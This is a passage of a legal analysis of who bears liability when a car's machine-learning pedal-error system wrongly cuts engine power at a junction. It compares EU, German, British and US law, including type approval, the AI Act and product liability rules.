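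| A working system makes at most one unwanted cut per 60 million km | Shadow-mode results | Many more than 200 unwanted cuts a year across a million cars |
| The test data represent the people who drive the car | Error rates by age, disability and country | A much higher error rate in one group |
| The maker will notice problems after release | Monitoring of data from customers' cars | Owners' complaints about cuts that the monitoring missed |

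The maker can use the measurements in the last column to judge when to stop trusting its own argument. UL 4600 calls such measurements *safety performance indicators*. If the cars recorded 500 unwanted cuts in the first year, the maker could not reasonably keep relying on a prelaunch test that predicted no more than 200.

Under UL 4600, an independent assessor checks whether the maker's safety argument is complete and whether the evidence supports it, but the standard sets no pass mark for the vehicle. A maker could still write a persuasive argument around a badly chosen target, so the assessor needs to question the assumptions as well as the calculations.

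### Attacks and software updates

UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates are binding where countries apply them, including in the EU and Japan. In the EU, they have covered all new cars since July 2024. They do not apply in the United States.

An attacker who could send false commands to the cut-off might stop many cars at once, so its safety depends partly on cybersecurity. Regulation 155 requires the maker to have an approved system for managing cyber risks throughout the car's life, and to monitor and respond to attacks. The limiter should therefore reject forged requests for a power cut as well as mistaken ones.

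Under Regulation 156, a maker that retrains the classifier must assess, before sending out the new version, whether it affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker may need a new or extended approval first. The maker must also tell the owner about the update and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state.

The approval may not catch the most important mistake, an unwanted accelerator cut, because Regulation 175 has no test for it. A retrained classifier could make this mistake ten times as often and still stop the car in front of the test obstacle. The maker would have to repeat its own tests to find the problem.

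Regulation 156 requires the maker to document the configuration of its vehicles before and after an update. These records could be more useful to an injured person than the approval. In the Nissan litigation, successive software versions made it hard to decide whether all the owners had the same defect. Good records would at least show which version the car was running when it lost power.

### What the EU AI Act requires of cars

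Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws. The cut-off fits the definition of a safety component both because it is meant to prevent injuries and because its failure could endanger people.

Yet most of the obligations for high-risk AI do not apply to it directly. The act puts the laws on vehicle type approval in a separate list, Section B of Annex I. For AI in products on that list, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) leaves only a few provisions in force, mainly the classification rule, a new article on testing and amendments to other laws. According to a recital, the drafters chose this route so that the act would not interfere with existing systems of approval and enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*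 reproduces part of that recital.

The act is meant to influence cars through later vehicle legislation. The European Commission's *Article 107* concerns the general law on type approval, and its *Article 109* the General Safety Regulation. Under both, when the Commission adopts certain new rules on AI safety components, the requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account". Those requirements include risk management, good training data, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy.

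Article 109 would probably not help someone whose ordinary car lost power, because it applies to rules made under Article 11 of the General Safety Regulation, which covers automated vehicles. One such rule is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Article 107 is more promising for a pedal-error system, but it has no deadline, and it provides only for requirements to be taken into account, which is weaker than imposing them.

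The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duty to take the requirements into account applies from the same date, so it did not cover the March regulation on automated vehicles, which the Commission had already adopted. For products whose makers must meet the high-risk requirements directly, such as medical devices, the start date moved to 2 August 2028.

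Article 60a, the new article on testing, lets EU countries allow real-world trials of high-risk vehicle AI under a plan agreed with an authority. A country could use it to allow trials of a prototype cut-off. The stated aim of such trials is to check the AI against the act's requirements, although those requirements do not yet apply to the finished car.

The amendments also moved machinery to Section B, but with a stronger obligation on the Commission, which must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by August 2028. An AI safety component in a factory machine will therefore have binding data and logging requirements by then, while one that controls a car's accelerator may not.

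### Standards as evidence in court

Nobody has to follow the ISO documents unless a law or contract requires it. In an American lawsuit, they usually serve as evidence of what was possible, what the maker knew and what other companies were doing.

The California Supreme Court considered such evidence in *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018). William Jae Kim was severely injured when he lost control of his Toyota Tundra pickup and went off an embankment. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which can brake individual wheels and reduce engine power, was not standard equipment. Toyota introduced evidence that no manufacturer made it standard in pickups at the time, and the jury found for Toyota.

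The court upheld the verdict but limited what evidence of industry custom can prove. A maker may not avoid strict liability by using custom to show that it acted reasonably, because strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. A car can have the same safety features as all its rivals and still be defective, as Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast* (2018) reports. But the jury may hear about custom when it helps them decide whether the design was as safe as it should have been. In Kim's case, the evidence was relevant to the feasibility and cost of alternative designs, according to the law firm White and Williams.

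If the power-cut case came to trial in California, the maker could therefore show that none of its competitors used an independent limiter, and argue that such a limiter would have been expensive or would have missed too many pedal errors, but it could not argue that following industry practice was enough. Jurors may find that distinction hard to apply, because the same evidence about competitors could support either argument.

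Courts treat compliance with a technical standard similarly. In *Howard v. Omni Hotels* (2012), a case about a hotel bathtub, a California appeals court held that a jury may consider such compliance when weighing a design's risks and benefits, according to Midpage's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018). Midpage's *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2016) cites *Pannu v. Land Rover* (2011), which confirmed that a trial judge has discretion to exclude even evidence of compliance with a binding regulation.

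Industry practice helps a maker more in a negligence claim, but it is still not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry working radios that would have warned them of a storm. Few tugs had such radios, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

Some states give more weight to compliance, but usually only to compliance with government rules. Texas presumes that a maker is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question, although the plaintiff can rebut this. ISO 26262 is not a government rule, and no federal standard covers unwanted accelerator cuts by pedal-error systems, so the maker of the cut-off would not get this presumption.

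Compliance with the ISO standards is good evidence that a carmaker considered the danger, but weak evidence that it chose the right limit. Carmakers and their suppliers help to write the standards, which leave the most contested choices to the maker. Two companies could both follow ISO 21448 and accept very different numbers of unwanted accelerator cut-offs. It would still be reasonable to argue for giving the standards more weight than this, because specialists write them, jurors have no experience of rating hazards, and a maker that gets no credit for careful work has less reason to pay for it.

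The maker's records may be more persuasive than the standard. If they show that engineers rated the crossing E2 to avoid the cost of ASIL D, or rejected an inexpensive limiter, a plaintiff has an alternative design and evidence that the maker knew about it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Pinto's fuel tank, partly because Ford had weighed the deaths and injuries the tank might cause against the cost of fixing it.

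A target of one serious injury in ten years could sound just as callous to a jury. Yet a maker that refuses to write down a target still accepts some risk and cannot check how much. A maker's best protection is to record, alongside the target, how many injuries the system should prevent, which safer designs it tested and why it rejected them.

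## A wrongful power cut under German, British and EU liability law

Suppose the classifier mistakenly cuts the power at the junction, and an approaching car hits the stranded one from the side. The crash injures both drivers and the passenger in the stranded car. All three have bills to pay long before anyone knows that the classifier made a mistake.

In Germany, the passenger and the other driver can usually get compensation from a motor insurer without proving that anybody was careless. In Britain, they have to prove that a driver was careless or that the car was defective. The carmaker may owe all three compensation in either country, but a claim against it is slower and depends on evidence about the software.

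### Germany: the keeper pays first

Section 7 of Germany's road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), makes a vehicle's *keeper* compensate anyone the vehicle injures in operation, even if the keeper wasn't careless. The keeper is the person who uses the vehicle for their own account, whether or not they own it, according to a 2026 bill in the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. The main exception is force majeure, which German courts reserve for extraordinary external events, so a mistake by the car's software would not qualify. The rule is stricter than Japan's rule for operators.

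Under Section 18 the driver is liable too, unless she proves that she was not at fault. She would need to show that the gap in traffic was long enough and that she pressed the accelerator. A recording showing that the pedal was fully pressed but the car hardly gained speed would help her. Whether she succeeds makes little difference to the passenger, because the keeper remains liable, the same compulsory insurance covers keeper and driver, and German insurance law lets an injured person claim directly from the insurer.

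The passenger has the simplest claim. A keeper can sometimes avoid liability by proving that even a very careful driver could not have prevented the accident, but this "unavoidable event" defence applies only between motor vehicles. *Halterhaftung bei Unfall mit dementem Fußgänger* (2021), a Bavarian judgment about a pedestrian with dementia, confirms that a keeper cannot use it against a pedestrian. The same should be true of a passenger who is not the keeper of either car.

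The other driver may recover less. When two vehicles cause an accident, the court divides the loss under Section 17 according to how much each contributed to it, and a moving car counts as a source of danger even if its driver does nothing wrong. If the other driver was speeding, his share of the loss grows. If he proves that the crash was unavoidable for him, he recovers everything.

The keeper of the stranded car cannot use the same defence if the accident resulted from a defect in the car or a failure of one of its devices. The keeper's insurer might argue that nothing failed, since the classifier worked as designed. A court would probably reject that argument, because a safety device that strands a car in front of traffic has failed in the ordinary sense of the word.

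The stranded driver is in the worst position. Section 8 excludes anyone who was operating the vehicle, so she has no claim under Section 7 against her own car's keeper. She can claim from the other car's keeper, but not if the crash was unavoidable for that car's driver. In that case, she depends on any accident insurance she has bought and on a claim against the maker.

The act also caps liability without proven fault at €5 million for all the people hurt in one accident, and at €1 million for property. If two people have losses of €6 million and €2 million, the court reduces both in proportion, to €3.75 million and €1.25 million. A claimant who proves negligence under the Civil Code can recover the rest, but if the car really did cut the power, there may be no negligent driver or keeper.

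### Why Germany's automated-driving rules do not fit

The caps double to €10 million and €2 million if the accident resulted from the use of an automated driving function. Section 1a defines such a function narrowly. Once activated, it must be able to control the vehicle, including its steering and speed, and obey the traffic rules. It must also be able to recognise when the driver needs to take over and give enough warning. The driver must be able to override it at any time.

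A pedal-error system does almost none of this. It never steers, it doesn't take over the driving, and it acts without warning against a driver who is already in control. Section 1b also doesn't give the driver the right to turn her attention away from the traffic. The power cut therefore falls under the ordinary rules, with the lower caps. Few injuries cost more than €5 million, but it is hard to see why the cap should be half as high for someone who needs lifelong care because the software controlled the car for only two seconds.

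The gap in access to data may matter more often. Germany has separate rules for vehicles that drive with nobody at the controls in approved areas. Their keepers must store data including the software version, the state of the safety systems and what triggered them. Anyone else who needs those data for a claim can demand them from the keeper. The people in the power-cut crash have no similar right under those rules, although the same information would probably settle their dispute.

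### German cases about braking for no reason

No published German judgment appears to divide the blame for a crash after an assistance system braked without cause. The closest cases concern drivers who braked or drove slowly for no good reason.

A German court normally infers that a driver who runs into the car in front was following too closely or not paying attention. In December 2024 the Federal Court of Justice held that this inference can apply even to a motorcyclist who falls off behind a hard-braking car without touching it, according to the legal publisher Haufe. But in May 2022 the Munich appeal court refused to draw the inference where the car ahead had braked hard for no reason, as the motoring club ACE (2022) reported.

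The closest case to an unwanted intervention is a Hamburg judgment of September 2022. A driver overtook an articulated lorry, pulled in and braked hard, and another vehicle ran into him. He said he had braked because of the traffic, and his wheels had then locked and kept him from accelerating. The court made him bear 70 per cent of the loss, according to the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association. The court reasoned that a car whose brakes malfunction on a motorway is extremely dangerous, so the alleged malfunction did not excuse him.

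That reasoning follows from keeper liability. A keeper who blames the car may clear the driver of carelessness, but is also saying that the car was more dangerous, and the keeper is liable for that danger. Each side's share of the loss still depends on what the other driver did. According to another report by the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the Brandenburg appeal court in 2016 split the loss equally between a man who was driving at 38 km/h on a motorway for no apparent reason and the lorry driver who hit him.

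Courts usually draw the opposite inference at a junction, where they assume that a driver who comes out of a side road and gets hit failed to give way. A driver whose car lost power would have to rebut this with the recorded data. Even then, the keeper would probably bear most of the loss, because a car that stops without warning across a main road is at least as dangerous as one that brakes on a motorway.

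A German court has considered phantom braking directly, but only in a buyer's claim. In LG Regensburg's *Online-Fahrzeugkauf, Verbraucherwiderruf, Schaltflächenbeschriftung, Sachmangelbegriff, Assistenzsysteme, Phantombremsungen, Gebrauchstauglichkeit* (2026), a man wanted to return an electric car he had bought for €46,870. A court-appointed expert test-drove the car and recorded it braking twice with no vehicle in the relevant space ahead. It slowed from 120 to 81 km/h in about ten seconds, and from about 105 to 69 km/h in about four.

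Those are average decelerations of 1.1 and 2.5 metres per second squared, far below emergency braking. The driver could cancel the braking both times by pressing the accelerator, and a following driver at a proper distance could have reacted in time. The expert also said that other makers' cars had the same problem. The court dismissed the claim.

None of these excuses applies to the power cut at the junction. The driver is already pressing the accelerator, so she has no obvious way to cancel the cut, and drivers crossing her path cannot protect themselves by keeping a following distance.

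### Britain: two acts about cars that drive themselves

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate anyone the vehicle injures while "driving itself", including the person in the driver's seat, without proof of fault. A vehicle counts as driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The stranded driver was steering, had chosen when to pull out and had to watch the road, so the act does not apply.

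The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. It also protects the *user-in-charge*, the person in a position to take over from the vehicle, from prosecution for most offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. This protection applies only when an authorised self-driving feature is in use. The act became law in May 2024, but ministers have yet to put most of it into effect. They aim to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, although they planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

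Full implementation will not help the people in this crash. A car from 2028 might have both an authorised motorway feature and a pedal-error system. If the motorway feature causes a collision, the insurer pays everyone, including the owner, but anyone claiming because the pedal-error system stranded the same car at a junction must first prove fault or a defect.

The stranded driver could be charged with careless driving. The 2024 act gives her no immunity from that charge, so she would have to rely on older law. In *R v Spurge* (1961), the Court of Criminal Appeal accepted that a sudden mechanical defect can be a defence to dangerous driving, but not for a driver who knew about the defect. A driver whose car had already cut its power at two junctions could not safely count on that defence.

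A civil claim for negligence has a similar weakness, because the passenger and the other driver must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. British law has no equivalent of the German keeper's strict liability. The courts can, however, make negligence easier to prove. In *Henderson v Jenkins* (1970), a lorry killed a man after its brakes failed because of hidden corrosion in a pipe. The House of Lords held the owners liable because they had not shown that they had taken proper care, given the lorry's history.

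An ordinary owner could probably defend against such a claim with a service record and by showing that the car had no earlier incidents. If the other driver was careful too, neither motor insurer has to pay for the injuries.

| Injured person | Who pays first in Germany | Who pays first in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger in the stranded car | A keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The insurer of a careless driver, if there is one |
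| Driver of the other car | The stranded car's insurer, perhaps with a deduction | The stranded car's insurer, if its driver was careless |
| Driver of the stranded car | The other car's insurer, unless the crash was unavoidable | The other car's insurer, if its driver was careless |

That leaves the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes a producer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence. Britain passed it to implement the EU's 1985 product liability directive and kept it after leaving the EU. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The car as a whole is the product, so the claimant does not have to show that software by itself is a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the act.

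### How German judges weigh an unavoidable false alarm

The leading German judgment on a safety device that acted at the wrong moment concerns airbags. In April 2003, both side airbags next to the driver of a BMW 330d went off although nothing had hit the car. The driver said he had driven through a pothole or onto the unpaved edge of the road. He also said that the airbags had injured an artery in his neck and that he had then suffered a stroke.

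The lower court accepted an expert's explanation that hard blows to the underside had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. Although nothing had broken, the sensors had misread the signal, as the classifier does at the junction. The court dismissed the claim because the state of the art could not prevent such errors.

*Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), overturned that decision. The court found the lower court's reasoning contradictory. The expert had said that makers could put ultrasonic sensors around the car to check whether anything had touched it before the airbags fired. If that was technically possible, the lower court had probably confused what the industry usually did with what it could do.

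Under the judgment, a court first asks which safer designs were possible when the maker put the car on the market. A design counts if it was ready for series production, even if no competitor used it, but not if it existed only as a plan or was still in trials.

The court then asks whether the maker could reasonably have been expected to use the safer design. The greater the danger to life and health, the more the maker has to do. The court also weighs production costs, buyers' habits, sales prospects and the ratio of costs to benefits. The judges compared this part to the American risk-utility test.

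If no reasonable design would have removed the risk, the court considers whether the maker should have sold the product at all, given how serious and likely the harm is and how useful the product is. If the maker may sell the product, it must still warn users about dangers they would not already know about.

The order of these steps matters for a pedal-error system. Suppose that over ten years a system prevents 200 serious injuries and its unwanted power cuts cause 20. It clearly does more good than harm, but the court would still ask first whether a better version, perhaps the limiter from the previous section, was available.

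In this invented example, the limiter reduces injuries from wrongful power cuts from 20 to one, but also blocks correct interventions that would have prevented ten injuries. The net reduction is nine injuries. At €5 a car for a million cars, that is about €560,000 for each injury avoided. A German court could well find that cost reasonable if the injuries are severe. The case would be closer if the blocked interventions would have prevented 18 injuries, because the net reduction would then be only one.

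Those totals count all the injuries equally, although the ten people might include drivers who pressed the wrong pedal, while the 19 had done nothing wrong. The court did not say in its judgment whether this difference in fault should count. Disregarding it completely would be harsh, since a driver on the main road never agreed to the risk and gets no benefit from the device. But many victims of pedal errors are pedestrians, who are just as innocent.

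The Federal Court requires warnings mainly so that users can decide whether to accept a risk and can protect themselves from it. A warning might lead the driver at the junction to wait for a longer gap, but it does not help the person in the approaching car.

BMW also argued that it could not have known of the danger. German law, like the 1985 directive, exempts a maker if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. BMW had recalled an earlier model in 1999 because its side airbags could fire by mistake, and had then changed the software again for the car in question. The court held that BMW's mistaken belief that it had fixed a known danger was no excuse. The test is whether the general risk of the design was knowable, not whether the specific fault in the plaintiff's car was.

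Hardly any maker of a pedal-error system based on machine learning could meet that test, because engineers know that classifiers make mistakes. A maker that has written down a target rate for unwanted power cuts has itself recorded the risk.

The Federal Court did not decide whether the BMW was defective. It sent the case back so that the lower court could establish which designs had been possible and what they would have cost. Carmakers often defend phantom braking by arguing that every comparable car does it. That argument helped the seller in Regensburg, because a buyer can expect only what is usual in goods of the same kind. Under the Federal Court's judgment, however, an injured person can ask for what was possible, even if comparable cars lacked it.

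### The new EU directive and the date of the car

The EU has replaced the 1985 directive with Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's directive *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024). The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so for years two nearly identical cars may fall under different laws.

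Which rules apply depends on when the maker supplied the individual car, not on when it first supplied the model. A car supplied to a dealer on 1 December 2026 comes under the old rules, even if the dealer sold it in February 2027. A car of the same model supplied two weeks later comes under the new rules.

| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Covered inside a car, disputed when sold separately | Expressly a product |
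| Moment for judging safety | When the product entered circulation | Can extend for as long as the maker controls the product, for example through updates |
| Access to the maker's evidence | Left to national law | Court must order disclosure once a claim is plausible |
| Proof of a defect | Entirely up to the claimant | Up to the claimant, with several presumptions |
| Damage to private property | Only above €500 | No minimum |
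| Injuries that appear late | Claim expires after 10 years | Up to 25 years |

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act, intended to take effect on that date. The Netherlands had also published a draft. If a country is late, an injured person cannot rely directly on the directive against a private carmaker. Courts must keep applying the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. The claimant may also be able to seek damages from the state.

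In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

### When a classifier is defective

Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. Most pedal-error classifiers don't learn inside the car, but the maker may retrain them and send out a new version, which the court must also consider. If an update makes a safe classifier cut power wrongly, the maker cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it was sold.

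A maker can also be liable for not sending an update that the car needed to stay safe. For example, an injured person has a good case if the maker learned from 500 unwanted power cuts that its classifier was dangerous and did nothing for a year. But a better product or a later update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, so owners of the previous version do not have a good case just because the maker releases a slightly more accurate one every spring.

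Another factor, more useful after a missed intervention, is that the court must take into account a product's failure to prevent harm if that is its whole purpose. A pedestrian could rely on this if a car hit them because its pedal-error system did nothing. The carmaker would answer that the product is the car, whose purpose is transport. The pedestrian could reply that the system is a component and therefore also a product. That seems right, but some misses must be tolerated in such a system, so not every miss can make it defective.

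### Getting the evidence, or doing without it

German civil procedure has traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents. Under the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. In a power cut case, testimony from a witness who saw the car stop at an open junction and a reading of the accelerator position would probably be enough. The claimant could then ask for the software version, the classifier's inputs and the maker's test results. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

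English courts already routinely order disclosure in larger cases, so this part of the directive would change less there. The British act has no close equivalent to the presumptions.

A court has to presume a defect in three situations, and each would work differently at the junction:

| What leads to the presumption | After the power cut |
|---|---|
| The maker withholds relevant evidence | Helps if the maker has logs and refuses to produce them |
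| The product breaks a binding safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Probably no help, since UN Regulation 175 has no test for unwanted cuts and the ISO standards are voluntary |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Strong if nothing was near the car, weaker if a parked van was just ahead |

The duty to disclose evidence covers only what the maker has recorded, and the EU's AI Act does not directly require a pedal-error system to keep logs. A carmaker that stores nothing could therefore be better off than one that stores a few seconds of sensor data and has to hand them over.

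A further presumption may close part of that gap. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and would still face excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure because the technology is complex. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so showing that it is likely is much easier. Learned classifiers are an obvious case for this rule because their parameters are hard to interpret.

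Once there is a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. A collision from the side can be expected after a power cut at a junction. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions, for example with data showing that the driver had lifted her foot off the accelerator.

Carmakers can fairly object that a driver who hesitated in the middle of the road now has a reason to blame the software. The best protection against such claims is the recorded pedal position, which helps honest makers more than others. For a car from before the change, the claimant must prove the defect and the causal link, helped only by national rules of evidence.

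### Whom the injured person can sue

Three companies might have contributed to the power cut in this example: a software firm that trained the classifier, a supplier that built it into a control unit, and the carmaker, which chose the threshold and installed the unit. The injured person can sue the carmaker and the maker of any defective component, including the software. If the carmaker is outside the EU, she can sue the importer instead. Each liable company owes her the full amount, so she does not have to work out their shares.

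The component makers have a defence of their own if the defect came from the design of the car or from the carmaker's instructions. The software firm might have supplied a classifier that gives a score between 0 and 1 and recommended intervening above 0.95, while the carmaker chose 0.80 to catch more pedal errors. The firm could argue that its classifier worked as promised and that the carmaker's threshold caused the power cut. That argument fails if the classifier gave the driver's ordinary press a score of 0.99, which is above both thresholds.

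The carmaker's defences look weak. It could argue that the law required this design, but no EU rule requires a car to cut the power at an open junction. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the airbag judgment makes that difficult for a known type of error. Under the directive, the maker must also keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the software. A country may abolish this second defence under certain conditions.

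Carelessness by the stranded driver would reduce her own claim against the carmaker, but not her passenger's. For example, if she had pulled out into too small a gap and the power cut made things worse, the carmaker would still owe the passenger full compensation.

The maker's best defence may be the car's age, because the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the car reached the market, or up to 25 years after if an injury is slow to appear. The average car on EU roads is about 12 years old, so many cars will still be in use after that right has ended. A substantial modification starts a new period. A large software update might count as one, but a routine correction probably won't. A German keeper, by contrast, remains liable for as long as the car is on the road.

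### Passing the bill back to the maker

Suppose the German passenger's losses come to €600,000, including €200,000 for hospital treatment. Her public health insurer pays the hospital, takes over that part of her claim by law and recovers the €200,000 from the stranded car's motor insurer. The motor insurer pays her the other €400,000, so it spends €600,000 in total on a crash that its customers may have done nothing to cause.

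The insurer can then seek reimbursement from the carmaker. Because the keeper and the carmaker were both liable for the same injury, a court divides the loss between them, mainly by how far each caused it. If the court assigns 90 per cent to the carmaker because the driver did nothing wrong, the insurer gets back €540,000. The insurer has to prove the defect first, and the new directive lets an insurer that has taken an injured person's place use that person's rights.

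Many claims against the carmaker will be too small to pursue. An expert report on a classifier could easily cost more than a €5,000 repair, so an insurer would rather pay for the repair and raise its premiums slightly. But an insurer with a million customers can notice a pattern that a single driver cannot, such as 40 similar crashes at junctions involving the same car model and software version. It could then spread the cost of the experts across all those claims, or negotiate a general settlement with the carmaker.

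The carmaker can in turn claim from its supplier, and the supplier from the software firm. Their contracts usually decide how much each pays and may cap the amount. Under the directive, a company that builds a small or very small firm's software into its product must keep to any contractual promise not to seek reimbursement from that firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm, because a contract between companies cannot take away her rights.

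A British motor insurer that has paid damages on behalf of a careless driver can also claim a contribution from the carmaker. But if the stranded driver took reasonable care, her insurer owed the passenger nothing and has no payment to recover. The passenger must then sue the carmaker herself and pay for the experts, or find a lawyer who will take the financial risk.
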